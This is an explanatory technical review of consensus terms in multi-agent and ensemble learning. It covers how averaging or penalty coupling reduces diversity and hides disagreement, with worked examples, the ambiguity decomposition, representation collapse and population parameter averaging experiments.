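# Consensus terms between learning agents: effects on diversity, disagreement and error-checking

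## What is a consensus term, and where can it act?

A consensus term is an averaging step, or a penalty in the training loss, that pulls the internal states or outputs of several learning agents towards one another. Engineers add one when they train a model across many machines, merge several neural networks into one, or need a team of agents to act together although each sees only part of the scene. This added similarity matters because a group of models is often worth the extra resources only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so that one can catch another's error.

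Three small neural networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits can serve as an example. Each network is an agent. Its weights are the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units, and training changes them. The values of the units in the middle layers for a given picture are the network's representation of that picture, or hidden state. The output is a list of ten probabilities, one per digit. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct digit, so a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6. Training uses gradient descent, which finds how to adjust the weights to lower the loss fastest, then adjusts them slightly in that direction.

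*Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics* (Ketcha Kouakep, Uann and Carletti, 2026) illustrates its method with three networks classifying a picture of a 3. Two classify it correctly and the third answers 9. Each network's loss contains an extra term that depends on the group's answer, so the third network is corrected by its neighbours' answers as well as by the correct label.

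### The pull towards the average

Let xᵢ stand for whichever state of agent i the designer wants to couple, fᵢ for that agent's own loss, and m for the average of all the agents' states. Each agent then minimises

fᵢ(xᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖xᵢ − m‖²

where ‖xᵢ − m‖² is the squared distance between the agent and the average, and λ, the coupling strength, sets how hard the consensus term pulls relative to the agent's own learning signal. Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, study this loss for federated learning, in which many devices train on data that stays on the device. With λ at zero, each device learns alone. As λ grows without limit, all devices end up with one shared model. For losses with a single well-defined minimum (which deep networks do not have) they prove that raising λ never increases the spread between the trained models and never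 lowers their average loss on their own data, though that loss stays at or below what the single shared model would give. Agreement costs the agents some fit to their own data.

One step of gradient descent shows what the penalty does. Its slope with respect to xᵢ is λ(xᵢ − m), so with a learning rate η the step gives

new xᵢ = xᵢ − ηλ(xᵢ − m) = (1 − ηλ) xᵢ + ηλ m

At each step, an agent moves a fraction ηλ of the way to the average. Suppose three agents hold the values 1, 2 and 6, with an average of 3, and ηλ is 0.1. After one step they hold 1.2, 2.1 and 5.7. Every gap to the average has shrunk by a tenth, and the average is still 3. If ηλ equals 1, the agents reach the average in one step, and if it is larger, they overshoot. In practice each agent's own loss also pulls on it, and the agents settle where the two pulls balance, usually short of full agreement.

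A penalty and a partial averaging step are therefore nearly the same thing. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, analyse a method with no explicit penalty, in which each agent takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values, then subtracts a step along its own gradient. *Stability of Decentralized Gradient Descent in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to plain gradient descent on a loss with a squared penalty, provided the product of learning rate and penalty strength is not too large. *Network Newton-Part I* (2015) concludes that, with a fixed step size, the method solves the penalised problem and not the original one, in which all agents must agree exactly. The penalty coefficient is one divided by the step size, so an engineer who picks a step size also sets the coupling strength, perhaps unintentionally.

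The two forms behave differently when the learning rate changes during training. A penalty's effect shrinks with the learning rate, but the effect of a separate averaging step does not. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues, 2023) moves each network 1 per cent of the way to the population average every ten training steps. Late in training, this averaging would have overwhelmed the networks' own learning, so the method scales the fraction down in proportion to the learning rate.

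A squared penalty pulls agents together more weakly as they get closer, so it tends to leave some difference between them. *Exact Decentralized Optimization via Explicit ℓ1 Consensus Penalties* (2025) penalises absolute differences instead, and in the solutions of that penalised problem the agents agree exactly.

### Four places where coupling acts

In the formula, xᵢ can be an agent's weights, hidden state or output. Agents can also influence one another through messages, without a consensus term in any loss.

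A consensus term acts most directly on weights, because those are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014) use a squared penalty to tie each worker's weights to a centre copy on a server, and describe the resulting pull as an elastic force. In *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021) use gossip averaging instead of a server, so each worker averages its weights only with its neighbours in a network. They track the consensus distance, which is the root-mean-square distance of the workers' weights from their average.

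Two networks with the same design and weights have the same hidden states and outputs on every input, but networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, makes its weights look quite different without changing its outputs. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to difference in behaviour, and averaging two separately trained networks usually produces a bad network. Zhang and colleagues started all their workers from the same random weights, and reported that the algorithm got stuck when the starting points differed. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues started from different random weights and still obtained networks that average well, so a steady pull can overcome the problem in at least some settings.

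When the coupled state is a representation or an output, training still changes only the weights, and the pull reaches them by backpropagation. The "fraction of the way" description is then only approximate, because a weight change that moves the state for one picture also moves it for others.

For representations, the clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats the agents' differing observations at one moment as several views of the same situation. A small network turns each observation into one of K codes, and its loss penalises mismatches between the codes from different agents' observations. Each agent then receives its code as an extra input when it chooses an action. The codes are discrete because continuous signals inferred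 by different agents would always differ slightly. The coupling is limited, because the codes come from a separate module that the reward signal does not train, and the loss does not act directly on the hidden layers of the networks that choose the actions. *CCKS* (2026) applies a similar alignment of inferred representations to agents that both train and act separately.

A consensus term can act on outputs by penalizing differences between the agents' predictions. In mutual learning, which Ketcha Kouakep and colleagues take as a reference point, two networks train side by side, and each adds to its loss λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Distillation is the one-way version, in which a student network learns to match a trained teacher that stays fixed. Different hidden states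 can produce the same output probabilities, so a penalty on outputs leaves the hidden states some freedom to differ.

Messages, by contrast, can influence an agent without any training or change to its weights. A language model generates its answer from its context, the text it currently has as input. If that text includes other agents' answers, its own answer can shift towards theirs. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) models each agent's opinion as drifting towards the average opinion of its collaborators, which is the same partial averaging step applied through text.

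The mechanism can work without language. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agents searching a 50-by-50 grid for a target. Each agent held a probability for every cell. Under one protocol, each agent broadcast at every step the five cells it considered most likely, and the others mixed these into their own beliefs, counting confident senders more heavily. Repeated mixing made their beliefs converge, although the agents had no trainable weights.

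Agents can also be similar before anything couples them. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) examines committees whose members are the same language model under different role prompts. Each member writes a short rationale, and a separate frozen encoder turns it into a list of 768 numbers. The similarity of these lists gives a score for how far the committee has collapsed. This score measures similarity in the written text, not in the model's hidden states. The members write their rationales before any consensus step, so the similarity comes from the shared model. An experiment that finds coupled agents to be similar therefore needs an uncoupled comparison group, or researchers may attribute to the coupling a similarity that was already there.

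### Why designers want it

The oldest practical reason for using a consensus term in deep learning is to reduce communication. In standard training across many machines, every machine averages its gradients with all the others at every step, and Kong and colleagues identify this exact averaging as a bottleneck. With a looser pull towards agreement, machines can communicate less. Zhang and colleagues had four workers contact the server every 1, 4, 16 or 64 steps while learning to classify small images. The established methods they compared against became highly unstable at 16 and 64, while elastic averaging with momentum converged faster at every setting. In Hanzely and Richtárik's formula, the number of communication rounds their method needs falls towards zero as λ does. Reducing communication and keeping agents different are compatible here because both require weak coupling.

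Designers also use consensus terms to make models easier to merge. An ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are averaged or put to a vote, requires running every member on every input. Running one network made by averaging their weights takes a fraction of the computation, but this network works well only if the members are similar enough to combine and different enough for combining them to help. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues aim for this balance, whereas consensus optimisation aims to make all the weights equal. Designers can therefore write almost the same update whether they are aiming to preserve diversity or remove it.

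A consensus term can also act on how agents coordinate their actions. In the StarCraft battles that Xu and colleagues use as a test, each unit sees only its own surroundings and cannot send messages. If every unit infers the same code, they can use it as a common cue to choose actions that fit together.

### Lost diversity and hidden disagreement

After coupled training, the three digit classifiers might all answer 3 to a smudged picture for any of three reasons. They may have learned different features that each support a 3, in which case their agreement is useful confirmation. The second possibility is lost diversity, where the coupling has led them to encode the picture in the same way, so they will misread the same smudges and two of the three votes add nothing. The third is hidden disagreement, where the agents still differ internally, or would judge differently if left alone, but their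 visible answers do not show it. For example, one network may still encode the picture as something close to a 9, while the penalty on outputs has trained its last layer to answer 3 along with the rest.

Hidden disagreement and lost diversity need different remedies. Hidden disagreement can in principle be recovered, because the information still exists in the agents' hidden states or in answers recorded before the agents influenced one another. Once diversity is lost, there is nothing left to recover, so the remedy has to be different agents or weaker coupling. Diversity can also be lost openly. An engineer who deliberately averages three networks into one gives up their differences, but nobody will count the result as three votes.

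Farr and colleagues describe a harmful loss of diversity that they call malignant epistemic herding. Their agents sometimes settled on a shared belief that was wrong, and the usual measures of coordination, such as how little the agents' beliefs diverge or how fast they reach consensus, could not distinguish this from success. The agents no longer disagreed by then, but their error went undetected. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking* describes a case closer to hidden disagreement. In its equations, an agent that works with conflicting partners still moves its opinion to the group average, but its underlying belief does not follow. This result is derived from a model of language-model agents, so it shows that the pattern is coherent but not how often it occurs.

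Either problem can start when the majority is wrong. As Ketcha Kouakep and colleagues note, if most networks misclassify a picture at some point in training, the group term penalises the ones that had it right. They partly counter this by multiplying the group term by each network's own loss, so that the term has little effect on a network that already fits the data. This safeguard requires the correct label, which is available in training but not when a group of agents faces a new question, and that is when people most want the dissenting vote.

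### From opinion pooling to learning agents

The averaging behind consensus terms is older than its use in machine learning. In *Reaching a Consensus*, DeGroot (1974) considered a group whose members each hold a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Each member repeatedly replaces their distribution with an average of the members' distributions, weighted by how much they trust each person. If chains of trust connect everyone, and the pattern of trust doesn't make opinions cycle forever, the group converges on one shared distribution. The weights determine whose initial opinion counts most. Suppose Ann listens only to Bob and Cat and trusts them equally, Bob listens only to Ann, and Cat listens only to Bob. The final opinion is then two-fifths Ann's initial opinion, two-fifths Bob's and one-fifth Cat's, regardless of how well informed Cat is.

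In DeGroot's model, members pool the opinions they began with and learn nothing new; distributed optimisation added learning. *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects* (2008) cites John Tsitsiklis's 1984 MIT thesis on decentralised decision making and his 1986 paper with Dimitri Bertsekas and Michael Athans on distributed gradient methods, while *Optimal Algorithms for Distributed Optimization* (2017) cites DeGroot himself. Removing the gradient step from the method that Yuan and colleagues analyse leaves DeGroot's rule. Kong and colleagues credit Lian and co-workers with combining gossip averaging with stochastic gradient descent for deep learning in 2017. Xu and colleagues then applied the agreement to inferred codes instead of weights. Language-model agents that exchange answers while their model weights stay fixed are close to DeGroot's original setting, a committee whose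 members revise their opinions after hearing one another's.

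## What does a consensus term do to the agents' states and errors?

Without the learning, a consensus term reduces to DeGroot's rule of repeated averaging. If each agent holds a single number, x(t) is the list of those numbers at step t, and W is a table with one row of weights per agent, then

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

No weight is negative, and each row of W sums to one.

### Pure averaging

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe a group of three agents. At each step, agents 1 and 3 each move to the average of their own value and agent 2's, while agent 2 moves to the average of all three. If the agents start at 2, 4 and 9, they hold 3, 5 and 6.5 after one step and 4, 4.83 and 5.75 after two, and they converge to 4.86.

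The final value, which can be calculated without running the steps, is a weighted average of the starting values. The weights p are those that another round of averaging leaves unchanged (pᵀW = pᵀ). Here they are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which gives a final value of 34/7, or about 4.86. Proskurnikov and Tempo call these weights the agents' social power. According to *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), an agent gains influence by being listened to, and gains more when its listeners are themselves influential.

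Agents reach agreement if a core of one or more agents influences everyone, directly or through others, and every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, which prevents opinions from cycling. The chains of trust need not run both ways between every pair of agents. The speed of agreement depends on the shape of the network, which a later section covers.

Once the agents have converged, nobody can tell from their states whether they ever disagreed, or which agent was the outlier, unless someone recorded the starting values. A group that started at 9, 4 and 2 would also end at 4.86, and so would a group in which every agent started at 4.86.

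Averaging also cannot take the group outside its starting range, because the lowest value never falls and the highest never rises. If every agent starts too high, the consensus is too high. A connected group also has little protection against one bad value. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) points out that a single manipulated agent can pull all the others any distance. If a fault changed agent 3's starting value from 9 to 79, the consensus would rise by 20.

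Averaging works well when the starting values are the truth plus independent noise. If each agent's noise has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. In the example, every agent ends up with variance 0.35σ², close to the 0.33σ² that equal weights would give.

An agent that puts all its weight on its own value never moves. If two such agents hold 2 and 9, a third that weights all three values equally settles at 5.5, and the three never agree. Learning agents fall between never moving and giving way completely. They move toward the group, but training on their own data keeps moving them back.

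### Averaging against a private target

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, analyse Friedkin and Johnsen's model of this kind, in which each person has a fixed internal opinion and expresses a compromise between it and their neighbours' opinions. Repeated averaging converges, but generally not to consensus, because the internal opinion enters every round. Bindel and colleagues note that each update minimises the squared distance to the internal opinion plus the squared distances to the neighbours' opinions. This sum is a loss with a consensus penalty.

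For agents pulled towards the group average x̄, the loss of agent i is

½(xᵢ − aᵢ)² + (λ/2)(xᵢ − x̄)²

where aᵢ is its private target, the value it would learn on its own. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

(xᵢ − aᵢ) + λ(xᵢ − x̄) = 0

Here each agent takes the average as given, but minimising the sum of all the agents' losses leads to the same equation. Now add the equation up over all agents. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the λ term disappears, and what remains says that the average state equals the average target, ā. Putting ā in place of x̄ and solving for xᵢ gives

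xᵢ = (aᵢ + λā) / (1 + λ)

and subtracting ā from both sides gives

xᵢ − ā = (aᵢ − ā) / (1 + λ)

Each agent's deviation from the mean shrinks to 1/(1 + λ) of its original size, the variance shrinks to 1/(1 + λ)² of its original value, and the mean stays the same. When λ is 1, each deviation falls to half its original size and the variance falls to a quarter. When λ is 4, the deviation falls to a fifth and the variance to a twenty-fifth.

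Suppose three agents have targets of 2, 4 and 9, and the true value is 3. The table shows the states they settle at for several coupling strengths. Spread is the variance of the states around their mean.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2, 4, 9 | 3.5, 4.5, 7 | 4.4, 4.8, 5.8 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared error of the mean | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
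| Average individual squared error | 12.67 | 6.17 | 4.35 | 4 |
| Spread | 8.67 | 2.17 | 0.35 | 0 |

At λ = 4 the average individual squared error has fallen by about two thirds, entirely because the third agent's drops from 36 to 7.84. The two best agents each started one unit from the truth, and their squared errors rise from 1 to 1.96 and 3.24. Weaker coupling would have helped one of them, since at λ = 1 the first agent is only half a unit from the truth. Scoring the agents one at a time therefore shows a large improvement, even though the error of their average state hasn't changed.

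A consensus term can also make a majority vote wrong even when it leaves the agents' average unchanged. Suppose the question is whether the quantity exceeds 4.2. Without coupling, the agents answer no, no and yes, and the majority is right. At λ = 4, the average is the same, but all three agents wrongly answer yes.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied the corresponding effect in people in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. According to their abstract, as quoted in MindBlog's *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"* (2011), social influence reduced the diversity of estimates without improving the collective error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and people became more confident without becoming more accurate. The three agents show the first two effects. Their original range, 2 to 9, contains the truth, but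 the coupled range, 4.4 to 5.8, does not, so an observer who used the range to judge uncertainty would be misled.

At a finite λ, the original disagreement can still be recovered by rearranging the formula to aᵢ = (1 + λ)xᵢ − λx̄, which gives the third agent's target as 5 × 5.8 − 4 × 5 = 9. In the terms of the previous section, this disagreement is hidden but not yet lost. Recovering it requires knowing λ. It also requires precise states, because the calculation magnifies small errors. If the states had been rounded to 4, 5 and 6, the recovered targets would be 0, 5 and 10. With stronger coupling, less rounding or noise is enough to erase the disagreement permanently.

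### Why the group's error stays the same

In every column of the table, the average individual error minus the spread is 4, the squared error of the mean. To see why, let y be the truth and split each agent's error into two parts:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − y)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y)

Averaging over the agents removes the last term, because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ average to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

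(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average individual error minus the spread, a result called the ambiguity decomposition. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) uses "ambiguity" to mean the spread of an ensemble's outputs. The short proof above follows *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004). The proof also works for a weighted mean, as long as the weights are non-negative, sum to one and are used in all three terms.

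As a check, individual error minus spread is 12.67 − 8.67 = 4 for the uncoupled agents and 4.35 − 0.35 = 4 at λ = 4. The consensus term reduces both individual error and spread by 8.32, so the agents' individual improvement comes entirely from lost diversity in their outputs.

In the decomposition, more diversity makes a group more accurate only if the average individual error stays fixed, and usually it does not. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* objects that a version of the formula popular in writing about the wisdom of crowds is true by algebra, so it cannot show that diversity helps. In the three-agent example, diversity falls by 96 per cent and the group's error does not change.

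Krogh and Vedelsby found the same trade-off when they tried to increase diversity. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples, and held back a different set from each network to make them differ. Holding back 40 examples per network gave about the same ensemble error as holding back none. In other set-ups, holding back examples could raise or lower the error.

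The decomposition guarantees that the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error. Brown and colleagues add that a member can still have a smaller error than the mean, as the agents at 2 and 4 do here, but nobody can tell which member to trust without knowing the truth.

### Spread as a warning sign

Calculating the spread does not require knowing the truth, and the average individual error can never be smaller than the spread. Strong disagreement therefore means that at least some agents are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which five networks disagreed most and requested the correct answer for it. The networks learned the square wave significantly better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

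Disagreement warns of error, but agreement does not show that the agents are right, since they can all agree on a wrong answer. A consensus term makes such cases more common. In the example, the uncoupled agents' spread of 8.67 accounts for about two thirds of their average error. At λ = 4 the spread is 0.35 and the average error is 4.35, so the spread accounts for only 8 per cent of the error. The group's answer is just as wrong as before, but the agents' disagreement gives much less warning of it.

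A consensus term also makes the agents' errors more correlated across many cases. Suppose the three targets are the truth plus independent noise of equal variance, so the agents' errors are uncorrelated at first. With λ = 4, the shrinkage formula cuts each agent's error variance to 36 per cent of its original value, but it raises the correlation between any two agents' errors from 0 to 0.89, so a second agent's answer adds little information to the first.

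Brown and colleagues give a decomposition that explains why the ensemble is still no worse. For M members, its expected squared error is

bias² + (1/M) × average variance + (1 − 1/M) × average covariance

where bias is the members' average systematic error. Coupling lowers the variance term and raises the covariance term by the same amount, and in this example the last two terms add up to a third of the original variance both before and after. How correlated errors affect a vote is a question for a later section.

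Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that spread can also be misleadingly high. They trained ensembles on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, either by training each network on its own loss or by training all of them together on the loss of their combined prediction. Separate training did better for all eight network designs. For five copies of ResNet-18, a standard design, test accuracy was 68.1 per cent with separate training and 62.7 per cent with joint training.

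Jeffares and colleagues trace the failure to networks that shift their predictions in opposite directions. The shifts cancel in the average but make the networks look more diverse than they are. Moving the first coupled agent in the example down by 10 and the second up by 10 would leave the mean at 5 and raise the spread from 0.35 to about 70, without adding any information. Spread is informative only when the agents differ because of what they learned separately, and both joint training and a consensus term interfere with that.

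The exact subtraction is also specific to squared error. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) proves that for the log loss used in the digit example, average loss minus a suitable measure of diversity gives only an upper limit on the ensemble's loss. For majority votes, the limit is four times that difference, which is often too loose to be useful. If the members are wrong 30 per cent of the time, the limit exceeds 100 per cent until their diversity passes 0.05. With these losses, a fall in diversity raises the limit but does not necessarily raise the ensemble's error.

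### When the mean does move

The mean stayed at 5 because all three agents were equally attached to their targets and the pull acted on them symmetrically. Hanzely and Richtárik give the general rule for losses with a single well-defined minimum. At the solution,

xᵢ = x̄ − (1/λ) × (slope of agent i's own loss at xᵢ)

and Hanzely and Richtárik show that these slopes sum to zero across the agents. With the squared losses above, that is the shrinkage formula again. With other losses the slopes still balance, but the mean can move.

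For example, suppose one agent's own loss is multiplied by four, as if it had four times as much data. With very strong coupling, the group ends at 3.5, close to the truth of 3, if that agent is the one at 2, but at 7 if it is the one at 9. Strong coupling favours the agent whose loss rises most steeply. This helps if the steepness reflects good evidence and does harm if it reflects overconfidence.

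One-way influence also moves the mean. Bindel and colleagues describe a star-shaped network with a leader who has an internal opinion of 1 and listens to nobody, and followers who all have an internal opinion of 0. Each follower settles at 0.5, so in a group of ten the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.55. If the leader listens to one follower, the leader settles at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3, and the mean drops to 0.37.

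In deep networks, the coupled states pass through further layers, so even a symmetric pull can change the average output. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is present in a picture, and 0 otherwise. One network has learned to detect the first feature and another the second. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, neither network nor their average can do better than always answering 0.5. If coupling their hidden states leads both networks to represent both features, each can compute the correct answer. But the networks could reduce the penalty equally well if each dropped the feature the other lacks. The linear formula cannot predict which will happen, so the effect on the group's error has to be measured.

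### Equivalent networks with different hidden states

The formula also assumes that a number means the same thing in every agent, which may not be true of hidden states. Suppose one network represents a 3 as (1, 0) and a 9 as (0, 1), while another does the reverse, and each has a last layer that decodes its own states correctly. The networks give identical answers on every picture, but their hidden states are far apart. A penalty on that distance pulls both networks towards (0.5, 0.5) for both digits. Averaging the states would remove the distinction both networks had learned.

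Rotating the hidden states, like swapping units, can leave every output unchanged. If the next layer is linear, an engineer can cancel the rotation by applying its reverse in that layer. A large distance between hidden states is therefore not proof of disagreement. Starting the agents from the same weights makes their units more likely to correspond, but it also makes the agents more alike before any coupling begins.

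### Collapse to a constant output

If a penalty only rewards matching representations, the agents can reduce the mismatch to zero by all producing the same list of numbers for every input. This collapse removes any difference between the agents, and it also makes the representations useless because no agent can tell one input from another. *T-REGS* (2025) describes collapse as the fundamental challenge when two networks learn to give similar representations to different views of one image.

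Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, produced the effect with two networks that share no weights. One turned pictures into lists of numbers, the other did the same for class labels, and training penalised only the squared distance between a picture's list and its label's. On handwritten digits and on small photographs, accuracy on the training set rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. Later in training, the loss shrank in step with the distance between the two closest label lists.

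In the simplified mathematical model that Yao and colleagues analyse, there is no collapse if every example can be matched to its class, but a small fraction of examples that cannot be matched consistently is enough to cause a slow collapse. If this carries over to coupled agents, their representations would gradually degrade because of the cases on which the agents cannot be reconciled.

When each agent also has a task to learn, the task loss resists collapse, because a constant output cannot distinguish a 3 from a 9. This is the role of the private target in the shrinkage formula. A module trained only to match, such as the code network of Xu and colleagues, needs some other counterforce. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists several in current use:

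- pushing the representations of different inputs apart;
- spreading inputs evenly over a set of categories;
- matching to a separate teacher network;
- stop-gradient, which treats one side of the comparison as a fixed target during an update, so that only the other side moves.

Yao and colleagues tested stop-gradient together with a small extra layer on the digits. Accuracy stayed high and the labels stayed apart, whereas without stop-gradient the labels kept getting closer together. The evidence is a single run of 200 passes through the data, and they caution that collapses could still happen occasionally.

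Another option is to penalise representations that vary too little across inputs. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that with such a term, the collapsed solution no longer has the lowest possible loss. Training can still fail to reach the lowest loss, however.

The counterforce's effect also depends on where it is applied. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied systems that apply it after a projector, an extra module behind the main network. From the start of training, a component common to all inputs dominated the main network's representations. The projector removed that component, so a term applied after it could not correct the problem. The projector's outputs could look well spread while the main network's representations were collapsing. The researchers added a constraint on the main network that applied only when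 its representations varied too little for what the projector's output required. This cut the collapse rate over ten random starts from 50 per cent to zero.

These counterforces keep different inputs apart within each agent, but they do not by themselves keep the agents different from one another. Two networks could satisfy every one of these terms with identical, richly varied representations and make the same mistakes.

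## How much diversity is lost when weights or outputs are averaged during training?

To measure what coupling does to deep networks, researchers can start by comparing the accuracy of a typical member with that of the ensemble. If the ensemble is much more accurate, its members make different mistakes, and if it is barely more accurate, their answers have become nearly the same. The experiments below date from 2015 to 2023 and use networks far smaller than current language models, so the mechanisms are likely to carry over better than the exact percentages.

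### A steady pull on the weights

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues designed PAPA, the population method described earlier, to get much of an ensemble's accuracy from a single network. Training starts with several networks, each with different random weights. They all see the same pictures, but each sees them in its own random order and with its own mix of alterations. These include blending two pictures, erasing a patch, pasting in a patch from another picture, and softening the labels so that the target is slightly below full confidence in one class. These differences lead the networks towards different solutions.

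Moving each network 1 per cent of the way towards the average every ten steps adds up over training. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 50,000 training pictures. At 64 pictures per step, one pass through them takes about 780 steps and includes 78 moves. If nothing pushed the networks apart, one pass at the full learning rate would shrink the gaps between them to 0.99⁷⁸, or 46 per cent, of their original size. Training lasts 300 passes, during which the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 and the pull towards the average falls in proportion, from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. At the end, averaging all the networks' weights produces the one network that the user keeps.

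The table shows the percentage of test pictures classified correctly for PAPA and for networks trained independently on the same varied data. VGG and ResNet are standard designs for image networks. CIFAR-10 is a similar collection with ten classes. The best independent network is the one that scored highest on a small set of held-out pictures.

| Data, design and number of networks | Best independent network | Independent ensemble | PAPA, averaged into one network | PAPA ensemble |
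|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16, ten | 77.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ten | 80.2 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11, ten | 94.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, three | 76.8 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of ten independently trained VGG-16 networks is 4.4 points more accurate than the best of the ten. An ensemble of ten PAPA networks is only 0.2 points more accurate than the single network made by averaging their weights. That averaged network is 1.6 points more accurate than the best independent network, but the PAPA ensemble is 2.6 points less accurate than the independent ensemble. PAPA is therefore the better choice when only one network can be run, and separate training is better when all ten can be, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also advise.

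In the linear model of the previous section, the members' improvement exactly offset their lost diversity. Here the loss was larger than the gain.

The extra networks in a larger PAPA population help during training rather than when the group votes. In single runs with VGG-16, increasing the population from three to ten raised the PAPA ensemble's accuracy from 78.9 to 79.9 per cent. The accuracy of the single averaged network rose by almost the same amount, from 78.7 to 79.7 per cent. By the end of training, the averaged network already included what the additional networks had learned.

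On ImageNet, the independent ensemble led the PAPA ensemble by only 0.3 points, but that comparison used three networks and a single run, so it is weak evidence that coupling reduces diversity less on harder tasks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the lead was 0.9 points with three networks and 2.1 with ten, so the small ImageNet lead is probably due in part to the small group. On ImageNet, too, the PAPA ensemble was no better than its own averaged network.

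### What the coupled networks share

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also compared hidden states, using five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. They reordered the units so that similar ones lined up, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of networks at four depths. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 100 per cent being an exact match. It was 31 to 49 per cent for independent networks and 88 to 98 per cent for PAPA networks. In both groups, it was lowest in the deepest of the four layers.

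The consensus term acted only on the weights, so this is indirect evidence of how one would affect hidden states. It does include the uncoupled comparison group that such a claim needs. However, reordering cannot undo a rotation of the hidden states, so the range of 31 to 49 per cent may understate how much the independent networks have in common and somewhat exaggerate the contrast with the coupled ones.

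Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues suggest that averaging lets each network pick up features that another has discovered. They point to a variant of PAPA that replaces every network with the population average every few passes. Accuracy rose by around ten points immediately after each replacement, dropped again in the first steps of further training, and then slowly recovered. If useful features spread to every member this way, each member improves, but all come to rely on the same features and make the same mistakes.

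Some of the benefit doesn't require peers. Averaging a single network's weights over the later part of its training, with some extra training time, raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.4 to 80.8 per cent in their tests. Adding the population average raised it to 81.9 per cent. Averaging both smooths out random fluctuations in training and combines what different networks have learned, so an immediate jump in accuracy could come from either effect.

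Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. Independent VGG-16 networks trained for ten times as many passes reached 77.4 per cent, against 79.4 for the average of ten PAPA networks. With ResNet-18 the figures were 79.9 and 82.1. Without the varied alterations, PAPA kept its advantage with VGG-16 but lost it with ResNet-18 (78.1 per cent against 78.2 for long training). The ResNet-18 result fits the idea that networks benefit from sharing only if they have learned different things.

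### How strong the pull must be, and when

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, pulling each network's weights toward the group average every ten steps, and varied the strength of the pull. Without the pull, the networks' average accuracy was 79.35 per cent.

| Fraction of the way to the average | Mean accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the averaged network |
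|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 78.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 per cent | 79.36 | 80.20 |
| 1 per cent | 79.39 | 79.99 |
| 5 per cent | 78.72 | 79.18 |
| 10 per cent | 78.47 | 78.83 |
| 50 per cent | 78.71 | 79.15 |

These are single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the gap in the first row is much larger. Each network there works well alone, yet their average is right only 1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among 100 classes. The pull was too weak to keep the networks' weights compatible. The networks average well once the pull passes a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, and pulling much harder brought no further benefit. In this set-up, the typical member gained almost nothing from coupling even at the best settings, and the improvement appeared only in the averaged network.

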